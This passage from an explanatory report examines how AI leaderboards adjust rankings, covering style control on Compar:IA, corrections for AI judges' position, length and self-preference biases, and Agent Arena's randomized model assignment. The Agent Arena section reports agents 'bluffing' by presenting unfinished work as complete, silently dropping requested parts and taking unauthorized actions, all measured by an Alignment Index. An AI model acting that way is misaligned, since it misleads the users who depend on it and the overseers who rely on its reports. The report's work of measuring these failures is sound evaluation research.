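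The estimates also varied by task. Bold text was associated with 38.9% higher odds of winning for requests for advice, 28.1% for coding and 15.1% for writing. For translation, the estimate was negative but not clearly different from zero. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds for coding and 6.1% lower odds for writing, which may be why they seemed to have almost no effect overall. These figures are rough because the researchers sorted prompts with simple keyword rules, and about a third ended up in "other".

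Still, they suggest that the constant-risk fallacy is a problem within a single leaderboard. Separate coefficients for each task wouldn't fully solve it, because code blocks are part of a good answer to a coding request and a model shouldn't lose points for using them there.

### Changes in rank

Adjusting for formatting left the order of the 116 models broadly similar, but several that format heavily fell far. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 models by at least ten places.

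| Model | Change in rank, formatting only | Change in rank, all features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | −19 | −48 |
| Mistral Small (March 2026) | −24 | −35 |
| Mistral Large (December 2025) | −21 | −33 |
| o4-mini | +13 | +28 |
| GPT-5.3 | +18 | +43 |

The choice of features thus changes the ranking, much as the choice of severity measure changed which hospitals were flagged in Iezzoni's comparison. As on Arena, the changes in rank make the changes in score look larger than they are. Adjusting for formatting changed which model had the higher score in only 5.3% of battles.

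Some changes on the public leaderboard were even larger. Compar:IA's ranking first appeared without style control, according to a forum post copied on the site's front page. The control is now on by default, and users can turn it off. Zilinskas and colleagues recorded its effect on July 27, 2026.

| Model | Rank without control | Rank with control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium (August 2025) | 2 | 28 |
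| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

These ranks differ from the study's own because they come from a different set of votes. The researchers note that GPT-5.3 looks more plausible in first place than in 47th, but that this impression rests on prior beliefs about the models. Some results were still odd with the control. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked 15 places below the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with ten places below without the control.

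### Agreement with capability tests

The researchers compared three versions of the ranking with seven capability benchmarks to check the adjustments against something other than votes. The main benchmark was the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure from the research group Epoch AI. Most of the others test a particular area such as science, mathematics or coding. The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which are 1 if two rankings have the same order and 0 if they are unrelated.

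| Benchmark | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for all features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific coding) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
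| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
| Aider Polyglot (coding) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did, but the 95% interval for every difference includes zero. The fully adjusted ranking agreed less than the raw ranking with six benchmarks and more with one, and again none of the differences was clear.

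The seven comparisons use the same votes and many of the same models, so one model in the wrong place can lower several of the correlations at once. Seven negative results are therefore weaker evidence of a pattern than they would be if the comparisons were independent. In that case, all seven would be negative only once in 128 times if the adjustment made no difference.

Most of the samples are also very small. In a sample of ten models, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers the correlation by 0.048 if they are four places apart on the benchmark and the swap puts them in the wrong order. That is about the whole drop for ARC-AGI-2.

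The result for the Epoch index is more informative. The interval for the change runs from −0.079 to +0.054, so adjusting for formatting probably didn't make the ranking of those 38 models a much better guide to capability.

The comparison leaves out the models that moved most on the public leaderboard. The researchers matched only identical versions of a model, and the Epoch index had neither GPT-5.3 nor the August 2025 version of Mistral Medium. That version is Mistral AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1* (2025), which the company advertises as having better tone and performance. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* lists a score of 133 for the predecessor, released three months earlier, compared with 140 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 155 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Unless the update made the model far more capable, second place probably overstated its capability, and the control moved it in the right direction. This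 is only one model, though, and its score could be quite different from its predecessor's.

Even a much larger sample couldn't show whether the adjustment removes bias. Suppose more capable models also use more bold text, and voters favor bold text for no good reason. This bias would help the more capable models, so removing it could make the ranking agree less with capability tests. In Compar:IA's data, models with higher raw scores did tend to format more (a correlation of 0.60), which is consistent with this explanation but also with good formatting making answers better. Benchmarks with fixed answers can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they don't measure how clear or useful an answer is to the reader.

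The researchers also compared Compar:IA with four versions of LMArena's ranking. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation with all four, by 0.008 to 0.072, but again no difference was statistically clear. The largest increase was for LMArena's style-controlled French ranking. Two rankings may well agree more after both are adjusted for similar features, whether or not those features deserve credit.

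Huang and colleagues found that controlling for style made almost no difference in their own arena. Across their ten chatbots, progress on capability benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73 with the raw scores and 0.72 with the style-controlled ones.

### Publishing both rankings

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side, choose the adjustments in advance, and state what each one removes. The gap between a model's two ranks shows how much its position depends on presentation, but not which rank is right.

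This advice is sensible because the results depend so much on the choice of features. Choosing the adjustments in advance also stops an operator from trying several and keeping the one whose winner looks most plausible. The drawback is that companies can advertise whichever rank is better for them. An arena also has to decide which ranking visitors see first, and many will probably look only at that one.

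The researchers also call for the kind of randomized formatting trial that Arena planned in 2024. Such a trial could test their prediction that, if bold text and headers help mainly by making an answer's structure visible, adding them should change more votes after a single prompt than in a longer conversation.

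## Correcting for the biases of automated judges

Style control and AlpacaEval's length correction deal mainly with differences between answers. An AI judge also has biases of its own. It may favor answers that are longer, appear in a certain position, or come from its own company's models. If it scores answers instead of picking a winner, it may also be strict or lenient overall, a tendency statisticians call severity.

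Leaderboard operators often respond to unstable rankings by running more comparisons. In *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026) argue that this doesn't help when the judge is biased, because more comparisons only narrow the margin of error around a wrong number. They estimate the judge's biases together with the models' strengths, using methods from educational testing, which also has to account for differences between examiners.

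### Bias terms for votes and marks

For battles, they extend the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = (a − b) + position + (affinity for A − affinity for B) + length term

The position term is the advantage of being shown first, and it is negative if the judge favors the second answer. Affinity is the extra credit a judge gives a model regardless of the answer's quality. Arena's left-hand-side and same-company terms work similarly. The formula doesn't need a term for severity, because a strict judge is equally strict with both answers.

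Severity matters when judges give marks, say from 1 to 10. For these, Katoch and colleagues use the many-facet Rasch model:

log-odds of scoring k rather than k − 1 = model's ability − prompt's difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for k

The thresholds allow the step from 9 to 10 to be harder than the step from 5 to 6, whereas a simple average of marks treats all steps as equal. Suppose a model has ability 1, and the prompt's difficulty and the threshold are both 0. With a lenient judge of severity −0.5, the log-odds of the higher mark are 1.5, or an 82% chance. With a strict judge of severity 0.5, they are 0.5, or a 62% chance. A model graded only by the strict judge would look weaker than an equally good model graded only by the lenient one.

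A judge's severity is a confounder, like a patient's age, because the model has no influence over it. But the regression can estimate severity only if the judges mark some of the same models. If one judge marks only model A and another marks only model B, a low mark for A could mean a weak model or a strict judge. The regression also assumes that each judge is equally strict with every model. A judge that is lenient only with models from its own family breaks that assumption, much as uneven recording of illness does in England's death ratios.

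### Estimates from MT-Bench

Katoch and colleagues fitted both regressions together to GPT-4's votes and marks on MT-Bench, a benchmark of multi-turn conversations. The last column of the table gives each estimate as the chance of winning an otherwise even battle.

| Bias | Estimate (log-odds) | 95% interval | Chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer shown first | −0.165 | −0.253 to +0.076 | 46% |
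| Answer longer by one standard deviation | +0.163 | +0.058 to +0.268 | 54% |
| Model from the judge's family | +0.411 | not reported | 60% |

They don't report any estimates of severity. The corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.80, which means they ordered about one pair of models in ten differently.

Position affects the ranking here because some models appeared mostly in one position. Claude-v1 was usually second and Llama-13B usually first. With the estimate above, a model that is second in 80% of its battles gains an average of (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.165 = 0.099 in log-odds, or about 17 points on the chess scale. Showing every pair of answers in both orders would remove this advantage without the need for a regression.

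Katoch and colleagues write that the estimate confirms the position bias, but the interval they print includes zero. The interval also extends 0.088 below the estimate and 0.241 above it, whereas such intervals are normally symmetrical. The paper has probably lost a minus sign, since an upper limit of −0.076 would make the interval symmetrical and exclude zero. Even then, we could infer little about a particular judge from the average. The standard deviation of the position effect across judges is 0.337, twice the size of the average, so if the effects follow a bell curve, about three judges in ten favor the first answer. The researchers also describe the votes as GPT-4's, so it is unclear who these judges are.

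The result for families is harder to explain. If GPT-4 gives OpenAI's models an undeserved 0.411, the correction should lower their scores. But Katoch and colleagues report that models affiliated with the provider received the largest upward corrections, while the others moved down. They don't explain why. The corrections for position and length could have outweighed the one for family, the marks, which the uncorrected ranking didn't use, could have raised these models, or the sign could be wrong. Until someone resolves this, the 0.411 is weak evidence of favoritism.

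### Telling favoritism from ability

A deeper problem with the family estimate is that, with a single judge, a model's ability and the judge's affinity for it affect the votes only through their sum. An OpenAI model with ability 1.0 and affinity 0 wins exactly as often as one with ability 0.6 and affinity 0.4. If GPT-4 really cast all the votes, we can't tell from them how much of the sum is affinity.

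The regression still produces a number because, like AlpacaEval's correction, it penalizes large estimates. A large estimate for one affinity term shared by all of OpenAI's models incurs a smaller penalty than a high ability estimate for each model. If OpenAI's models really were better than the rest, the regression would therefore attribute part of their lead to favoritism.

Adding judges from other model families only partly corrects for self-preference. Suppose a GPT judge puts GPT's model 0.4 ahead of Claude's, and a Claude judge puts it 0.4 behind. The models might be equal, with each judge favoring its own by 0.4. Or GPT's model might be 0.4 better, with the GPT judge unbiased and the Claude judge favoring its own by 0.8. Both explanations fit the votes equally well, so choosing between them requires evidence about the answers' quality from outside the two judges.

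### Human scores as the standard

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as that evidence. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts, and the same nine models then scored all the answers on six qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. Three trained people scored each answer on the same scales. The regression is

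judge's score = judge's leniency + slope × human score + self-bias + family bias + effect of the quality scored + error

The self-bias term applies only when a judge scores its own answer, and the family term only when it scores another model from its family. Each judge has its own leniency and slope, so a lenient judge doesn't appear biased just because its scores are higher than people's.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores justified. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on whether they were faithful to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favored other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The self-bias was small, about 0.02 on a scale where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but the gap between GPT-4o and Claude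 3.5 Sonnet was also small.

Human scores are an imperfect standard because people disagree. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance level) to 1 (perfect), averaged only 0.28, although it was 0.47 for helpfulness and completeness. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most answers got high scores, which makes agreement by chance more likely.

Noise in the human scores can create the appearance of self-bias where none exists. Suppose a fair judge writes answers that are truly 0.10 better than other models' answers. If half of the variation in human scores is noise, the estimated slope falls by half. The regression then attributes only 0.05 of the gap to quality and counts the other 0.05 as self-bias. The error reverses for a weak judge, which then seems to underrate itself. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern, since GPT-4o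 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were strong models and Llama 3 8B was one of the weakest. However, the results were similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with scores from AI judges of other families, which is evidence against this explanation.

The method also assumes that AI judges and people rate style the same way. If a judge rates a cheerful tone higher than people do and also writes cheerfully, the regression will count that difference as self-bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues checked this for length and found it made almost no difference to their estimates, but they did not check tone or formatting.

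### Right answers as the standard

Tests with known answers avoid the disagreement between human raters. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had AI judges compare their own answers with other models' on mathematics, factual questions and coding. On mathematics questions where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time.

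A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to recognize the right answer whoever wrote it, so the 86% isn't necessarily favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measuring how much less often the judge chooses the replacement. For open-ended tasks, where no answer is strictly wrong, the paper uses answers that other AI models judged to be worse.

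| Judge | Task | Probability of choosing its own wrong or worse answer | Excess over another model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Factual questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval prompts | 43.5% | 22.9 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

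Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the preference judges showed for other models' bad answers. This suggests that earlier studies greatly overstated the problem. But the average may understate the problem for leaderboards, because larger judges still tended to favor themselves more, and operators usually want a capable judge. Some figures for large judges are rough because strong models make few mistakes; the mathematics figure for Qwen2.5-72B comes from just 20 questions.

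### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

A judge may prefer its own answers because of their style. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested this by rewriting answers in other styles while trying to keep their meaning. Self-preference fell but did not disappear, so style probably explains part of it.

Experiments like this avoid the main weakness of regression on votes, which can attribute the effect of better content to presentation. If two answers differ only in formatting, a consistent preference between them must come from the formatting.

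*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five AI judges on 375 pairs of answers. Some pairs had the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, and the judges saw these in both orders. Others paired a short answer with an AI-expanded version that was meant to add no facts. A third group paired a complete answer with a version cut to about 40% of its length. The bias scores for Markdown and expansion are the share of verdicts favoring the formatted or longer version minus the share favoring the other, so 0 means no bias.

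| Judge | Markdown over plain prose | Longer over shorter version | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 | 96% |

All five judges could recognize a more complete answer, but three also rewarded padding. A single length coefficient would therefore be wrong for some judges. The preference for Markdown depended on the task. For Claude, it was +1.00 in mathematics and zero in creative writing, though each figure comes from only ten questions.

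When both answers in a pair were identical, no judge favored either position by more than 0.04, but this test is easy because the judge can declare a tie. In a separate test on MT-Bench, Soumik ran each comparison in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts disagreed. This raised ties from 3% to 14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the order of the answers still seems to affect close decisions.

A judge can come to agree more closely with people without becoming less biased. On MT-Bench, a prompt that asked for reasoning and marks on five criteria, with the answers shown in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human votes from 58.0% to 69.5%, but its preference for Markdown also rose slightly, from 0.68 to 0.73. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates the same problem with simulated marks for short written requests. The AI marks correlated at 0.88 with the average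 human mark and met the usual standards of agreement, even though Kishore had built a bias toward longer texts into the data.

### People's votes on edited answers

Comparable experiments with human voters are scarce. Soumik ran a very small one, in which Soumik and one other person compared 30 of the pairs with and without Markdown. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five AI judges chose it for 73% to 97% of the same pairs. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so they may have had little real preference.

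In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment. They used GPT-4o to make answers longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, with 100 pairs for each change. Three people voted on each pair. The voters were paid participants recruited through Prolific, except that the researchers judged the vague answers themselves because the questions needed expert knowledge.

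People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, compared with 60.1% for reward models. They chose the more technical version 20.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for reward models. They chose the more flattering version about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. But people liked structure about as much as the reward models did, which chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time.

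Longer answers tend to win on Arena, but people in this experiment usually rejected an answer that GPT-4o had lengthened. One explanation is that long answers on Arena win largely because of their content. If so, style control subtracts too many points for length.

The comparison is only suggestive. Only 89 of the length pairs produced a clear majority, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points. The prompts were all single-sentence questions, whereas Arena's prompts include long and difficult tasks. Voters also had to explain their choices in writing, so they probably read more carefully than typical Arena visitors do.

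### Edits that change too much

An AI model that rewrites an answer often changes more than it was told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrected typos whatever the instruction. If an experimenter compares the original with the rewrite, a judge's dislike of typos can look like a preference for the feature under study.

Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting each answer twice. To study length, they would have the AI model lengthen an answer, then shorten the result, and compare the two rewrites with each other rather than with the original. Rewriting corrects the spelling in both versions, so that change does not affect the comparison. To test the method, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect a reward model's score. Comparing originals with single rewrites showed an apparent effect,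 while comparing the two rewrites showed an effect near zero. When they applied the method to real reward models, the effect of length was much smaller than simple correlations had suggested.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used this method too, but it works only if the accidental changes are the same in both directions. That is plausible for typos but much less so for content. An AI model asked to lengthen an answer may add facts, and one asked to shorten it may drop some. In one of their examples, the short answer is that regular exercise improves heart health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds that the exercise should last at least 30 minutes a day, but describes the benefits only as ones people "may experience". A voter could reasonably prefer either version for its content.

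Some errors are more basic. In Soumik's experiment, 16 of the 50 "expanded" answers were shorter than the originals, so the analysis had to use their actual lengths. Bharadwaj and colleagues' appendix gives the instruction for removing flattery where the instruction for removing structure should be. This may only be a copying mistake, but if they used that instruction, the "unstructured" answers could have kept much of their structure, and the 89.5% figure would be hard to interpret.

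## Agent Arena's random assignment of models

Experiments with edited answers keep the content the same and vary the presentation. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that Arena opened in June 2026, randomly assigns a model to each of the site's visitors for a different purpose. It ranks models by how well they carry out long tasks for those visitors.

In Agent Mode, a visitor asks for something like a website, a research report or a fix for broken code. An agent, meaning an AI model that can take actions as well as write, works on the request using tools such as web search and bash, a program that runs typed commands. Arena picks the model when the session starts and never reveals its name. One session can contain several tasks and hundreds of messages. Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% were mainly about writing code.

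### From sessions to scores

The visitor sees only one agent's work, so there are no battles and the Bradley–Terry model doesn't apply. Arena instead scores sessions on several "signals" (initially five).

| Signal at launch | What Arena measured |
| --- | --- |
| Confirmed success | The user's last click on "approve" or "disapprove" for a task |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more explicit praise than complaint |
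| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it |
| Bash recovery | How many commands the agent needed to get one to work after an error |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist |

For each signal, Arena estimates a treatment effect, which compares a model with a baseline, usually an equal chance of every model:

effect of model M = average result if every session used M − average result if sessions drew models from the baseline

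Nobody can observe either average directly, because each session has only one model. But random assignment makes M's own sessions a fair sample of all sessions, so their average can stand in for the first term. The chance of drawing a given model may vary from session to session, and Arena corrects for this with weights:

weight = model's chance under the baseline / model's actual chance in that session

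effect of M = (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights), over M's sessions
− (sum of weight × result) / (sum of weights), over all sessions

This is a self-normalized estimator. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of sessions, so each term is a weighted average.

In a hypothetical example, two models share the site for two weeks, and tasks are harder in the second week. Arena gives model A 80% of the sessions in week 1 and 20% in week 2. The baseline is 50% for each model.

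| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week 1 | 800 sessions, 640 successes (80%) | 200 sessions, 168 successes (84%) |
| Week 2 | 200 sessions, 120 successes (60%) | 800 sessions, 512 successes (64%) |
| Unweighted success rate | 76% | 68% |
| Weights, week 1 and week 2 | 0.625 and 2.5 | 2.5 and 0.625 |
| Weighted success rate | 70% | 74% |
| Effect (overall average 72%) | −2 points | +2 points |

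Model A looks better without the weights only because most of its sessions came from the easier week. The same reversal makes crude death rates misleading, but Arena knows the exact chance of each assignment, so it doesn't have to estimate risk, as hospital rankings do for patients.

The headline score, "net improvement", is the equally weighted average of the effects on all the signals. In the launch ranking of 18 entries, Arena put GPT-5.5 (High) first at +10.7% and Grok 4.3 last at −25.1%.

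### What chance balances

Unlike risk adjustment, random assignment also balances factors nobody records, such as users' patience or how clearly they explain what they want. If Arena had divided one week's 128,244 sessions evenly among 18 models, each would have had about 7,100. The share of those sessions spent on writing code would typically have differed from the average by less than half a percentage point. Random assignment also keeps hard tasks from being screened out in advance, the way surgeons can turn away frail patients. Hospital researchers have come close to random assignment only in special cases, such as the ambulance studies.

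The balance holds only among models that are on the site at the same time. A model that joined in October has no sessions from June, and weighting cannot make up for their absence. The tasks may also have changed between those months. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists a connection to the code-hosting site GitHub in August and connections to services such as Gmail in October, which let users bring new kinds of work. Users may also become harder to please, as they did on Chatbot Arena, and without battles this would lower the scores of models with more recent sessions. Arena reduces this problem by giving recent sessions more weight.

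Arena (2026) explains in *How to use Agent Mode on Arena* that the system may switch models during a session when a response is likely to fail and break the session. The comparison stays fair if such a session still counts toward the original model's results. If Arena dropped these sessions, the results for a model that often failed would leave out some of its worst sessions.

### Scores that depended on the model's own mistakes

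Random assignment makes all of one model's sessions comparable with all of another's, but not subsets selected by something that happened after the sessions began. Two of the original signals used such subsets, and Arena corrected them in the fall of 2026.

The old steerability score measured only how the agent responded when a user corrected it. Suppose model B makes 5 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 3 of them when corrected, for a score of 60%. Model A makes the same 5 mistakes and also fixes 3, but it makes another 20 easy-to-fix mistakes that B avoids, and fixes 18 of those. A's score is 21 out of 25, or 84%. A is strictly worse to work with, but these extra mistakes raise its score above B's.

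Arena announced the fix on September 30, explaining that under the old score a model that made more mistakes "had more chances to 'pass'", while one that got things right the first time earned no credit. The newest models needed fewer corrections, which the old score did not reflect. The new score covers every turn that Arena can judge and counts repeated corrections more heavily than a single one that the agent resolves immediately. In a simplified version that counts every corrected turn as a failure, A would score 75% and B 95%.

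The bash score had a similar fault. It counted how many commands an agent needed to recover from an error, so it left out error-free sessions and gave agents no credit for avoiding errors. It also treated any working command after an error as a recovery, even an unrelated one. On October 12 Arena replaced it with "Bash Reliability", which measures failures per command. An AI judge now decides what counts as a failure, because the previous rules had flagged some correct tests and empty searches as errors and missed errors hidden inside longer commands. Many models' scores changed, but Arena changed the measure and the way it detects errors at the same time, so the shifts don't show how much leaving out error-free sessions had mattered by itself.

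Both corrections count successes as well as the turns or sessions with mistakes. Dranove and colleagues similarly looked beyond the patients whom New York's surgeons had chosen.

It is still reasonable to ask which model recovers best from a mistake, the question behind the old scores. Assigning models to whole sessions can't answer it, because different models get into different kinds of trouble. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose randomizing again at chosen points within a session. In one of their experiments, an agent handles orders for simulated customers. Each time it proposes an eligible action, a virtual coin toss determines whether a reviewer checks the action first, so the reviewed and unreviewed actions have comparable histories. Reviewing raised the success rate for several kinds of order. Arena could study recovery the same way, by randomly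 choosing which model takes over after an error.

Some of the current measures may still depend on what the model does. A model that fails 2 of 10 commands has a failure rate of 20%, but adding 10 trivial commands that can't fail lowers the rate to 10%. Unhappy users who leave without clicking can also skew approval rates. Suppose two models each satisfy 60 of 100 users, all of whom click "approve". All 40 of the first model's unhappy users click "disapprove", but only 20 of the second model's do. If Arena counts only the clicks, the first model scores 60% and the second 75%.

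Arena dealt with a similar issue when it added costs to the leaderboard in August. Later tasks in a session cost more because the agent has to reread a longer history, and users stay longer with models they like, so a simple average would have made popular models look expensive. Arena counts at most the first three tasks of each session, which reduces the distortion but doesn't eliminate it, because the model also influences whether there is a second or third task.

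### The version of November 18

Arena revised the leaderboard again on November 18, 2026, and renamed it the Agent Arena Index. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the announcement, the index now covers more than 10.9 million sessions. Arena renamed "Confirmed success" to "Task Completion" but still measures it the same way. It retired the tool-hallucination signal because leading models now rarely call tools that don't exist. The index averages the four remaining signals with equal weight: task completion, praise, steerability and bash reliability. Arena also publishes six narrower indexes, including ones for coding, chat and tool use.

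The update also changed the reference point. Scores used to be relative to the average model, so a model's score could fall when a strong competitor was added. For example, if three models succeed in 60%, 70% and 80% of sessions, the best is 10 points above average. Adding a model that succeeds in 90% raises the average to 75% and cuts the 80% model's lead over the average to 5 points. Arena now anchors the scores to a fixed set of established models, and users can still switch to the raw scores.

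### Approval without checking

Because Agent Arena assigns models at random, differences in praise between models come from the models themselves, apart from chance. But users may be praising a clear, friendly summary rather than the quality of the work it describes. Random assignment removes confounders but not the effects of mediators such as tone and formatting, and Arena's published estimator has no equivalent of style control. Arena retired the tool hallucination signal on November 18, leaving four signals, three of which depend on how users react. Users' reactions therefore have more influence over the ranking than they did when there were five signals.

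Users may well approve incomplete work, too, if they don't notice what is missing. When an opening request had several explicit parts, Arena found that agents covered every part 58% of the time, left one incomplete 34% of the time and silently dropped one 8% of the time. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents unfinished work as complete.

In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to catch such behavior, using 90,000 sessions with 27 models. It counts actions the user didn't authorize, false claims about what the user said, and false claims that a task is complete. On November 17 Arena stopped relying on users to object and had AI judges from several companies read each sampled session in full, flagging it only if a majority agreed. Most models' failure rates rose, partly because the criteria were clearer, so the increase doesn't measure how much users had missed.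 But the judges could catch failures that no user had mentioned. In one of Arena's examples, a user asks for slides covering everything in some notes, and the agent covers seven of the eight points without mentioning the omission. Such failures lower a model's score on the Alignment Index, but the main index still counts the user's approval as a success.

Agent Arena could measure the effect of presentation directly. So far it has randomized only the model, but its formula also allows it to randomize other parts of an agent, such as the system prompt, which gives the model its standing instructions. Arena could tell half of the agents to report their work in plain text and the other half to use headers and bold text, then compare how much praise each group receives.

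### Prompt mix

A treatment effect is an average over the tasks that people bring to Agent Mode. Random assignment gives every model the same mix of tasks, but a company or a reader may have a very different mix. Suppose model X has an effect of +10 on coding and −2 on chat, while model Y has +2 and +6. If half of the tasks are coding, both average +4. If 70% are coding, X averages +6.4 and Y +3.2. Both comparisons are unbiased for their own mix of tasks.

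Arena's data show that models' rankings vary by type of task. In August, Arena divided more than 1.7 million sessions into three overlapping categories and found that 69.1% of tasks involved office work, 39.0% chat and 38.8% code. Claude Opus 5 (High) ranked first overall and for office work, but GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for code and another version of Claude Opus 5 ranked first for chat. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eighth overall and third for chat. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did respectably on code but ranked more than 20 places lower on chat.

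Separate rankings like these are a form of stratification, which compares models only on similar tasks. The comparison remains a fair experiment if the category depends only on the user's opening request. If Arena assigns the category from the whole session, the model can affect it, for example when a good answer to a research question leads the user to ask for a program. That would bring back the selection problem of the old steerability score.

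Arena's older text leaderboard also has stratified versions. The expert version includes only the hardest prompts from expert users (LMArena, *Studying the Frontier*). The occupational versions use prompts associated with particular professions (Arena, 2026, *How to see AI Rankings in Arena Leaderboards*), so a student's question about contract law could count toward a legal ranking even though no lawyer judged the answers.

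### Voter mix

People may prefer different models even for the same task. In *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage*, Gu, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied more than 580,000 prompts and 100,000 battles from SEAL Showdown. They found that users' professions, not just their topics, strongly affect which models they prefer. Sorting by prompt alone would miss some of these differences.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that even perfect data on battles can conceal such a division. Its example has two populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, tastes are more varied: a is the favorite of 50% of users, b of 30% and c of 20%. The researchers chose the rest of the second population's preferences so that every pair of models splits the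 vote 60 to 40, as in the first. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both populations the same ranking, with a first and f last.

Suppose users try only the top three models. Everyone in the second population finds their favorite, while 40% of users in the first see only the three models they like least. Replacing c with f would give everyone their favorite, but the operator can't tell from the totals for each pair which population it has.

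The researchers propose a standard called local stability. A list of k models is locally stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer it to every model on the list. The list a, b, c fails in the first population because 40% of users prefer f to all three, which exceeds the limit of one third. The list a, b, f passes. In a full ranking, the top k models must meet the standard for every k, so that each large group of users finds something it likes near the top.

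Haghtalab and colleagues also designed a voting procedure for choosing a list of k models that comes close to this standard. Each user makes several comparisons, roughly in proportion to k, because isolated votes don't show which preferences the same person holds. The mathematical guarantee is loose: a model left off the list could still be preferred by about 16/k of users, which rules out nothing when k is 16 or less. In simulations partly based on LMArena's data, the procedure did much better than the guarantee, while the Bradley–Terry ranking sometimes violated the standard.

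Agent Arena's averages can hide the same kind of division. A model that succeeds for 70% of users in every group gets the same score as one that succeeds for 95% of a group making up 60% of users and 32.5% of everyone else. But because Arena assigns models at random, assignment is also random within any group defined before the session starts. If Arena asked users for their profession when they signed up, it could estimate a separate effect for each profession without adjusting for who got which model.

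## What the cases share, where they differ and what sound adjustment requires

The table compares the hospital and AI cases by what they adjust for, who records it, when it arises and what researchers have used as an outside standard to check the result.

| Case | Adjusts for | Who records it | When it arises | Outside standard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's report cards | About 40 risk factors, such as age | Surgery departments, with state audits | Before surgery | Outcomes of all heart-attack patients |
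| England's death ratios | Age, type of admission, other illnesses | Hospitals | Mostly before treatment | Doctors' reviews of deaths |
| Medicare's ratings | Age and illnesses | Hospitals and doctors, in insurance claims | Mostly before treatment | Ambulance assignment, hospital closures |
| AlpacaEval | Answer length | Operator | While the model answers | Votes on Chatbot Arena |
| Arena's style control (including Llama 4) | Length and Markdown | Operator | While the model answers | None reported with the method |
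| Arena's converted chats | Side of the screen, company behind earlier turns | Operator | Before the model answers | None reported with the method |
| Compar:IA | Length and formatting | Operator | While the model answers | Capability benchmarks |
| Corrections for AI judges | Position, length, model family, severity | Researchers | All but length before the model answers | Human scores, known answers |
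| Agent Arena | Each model's chance of assignment | Operator | Before the session | AI judges' reading of sessions |

Hospitals supply the data used in their own ratings, whereas leaderboard operators count words and bold passages themselves, so nothing like upcoding is possible. But developers still decide how long and how heavily formatted their models' answers are.

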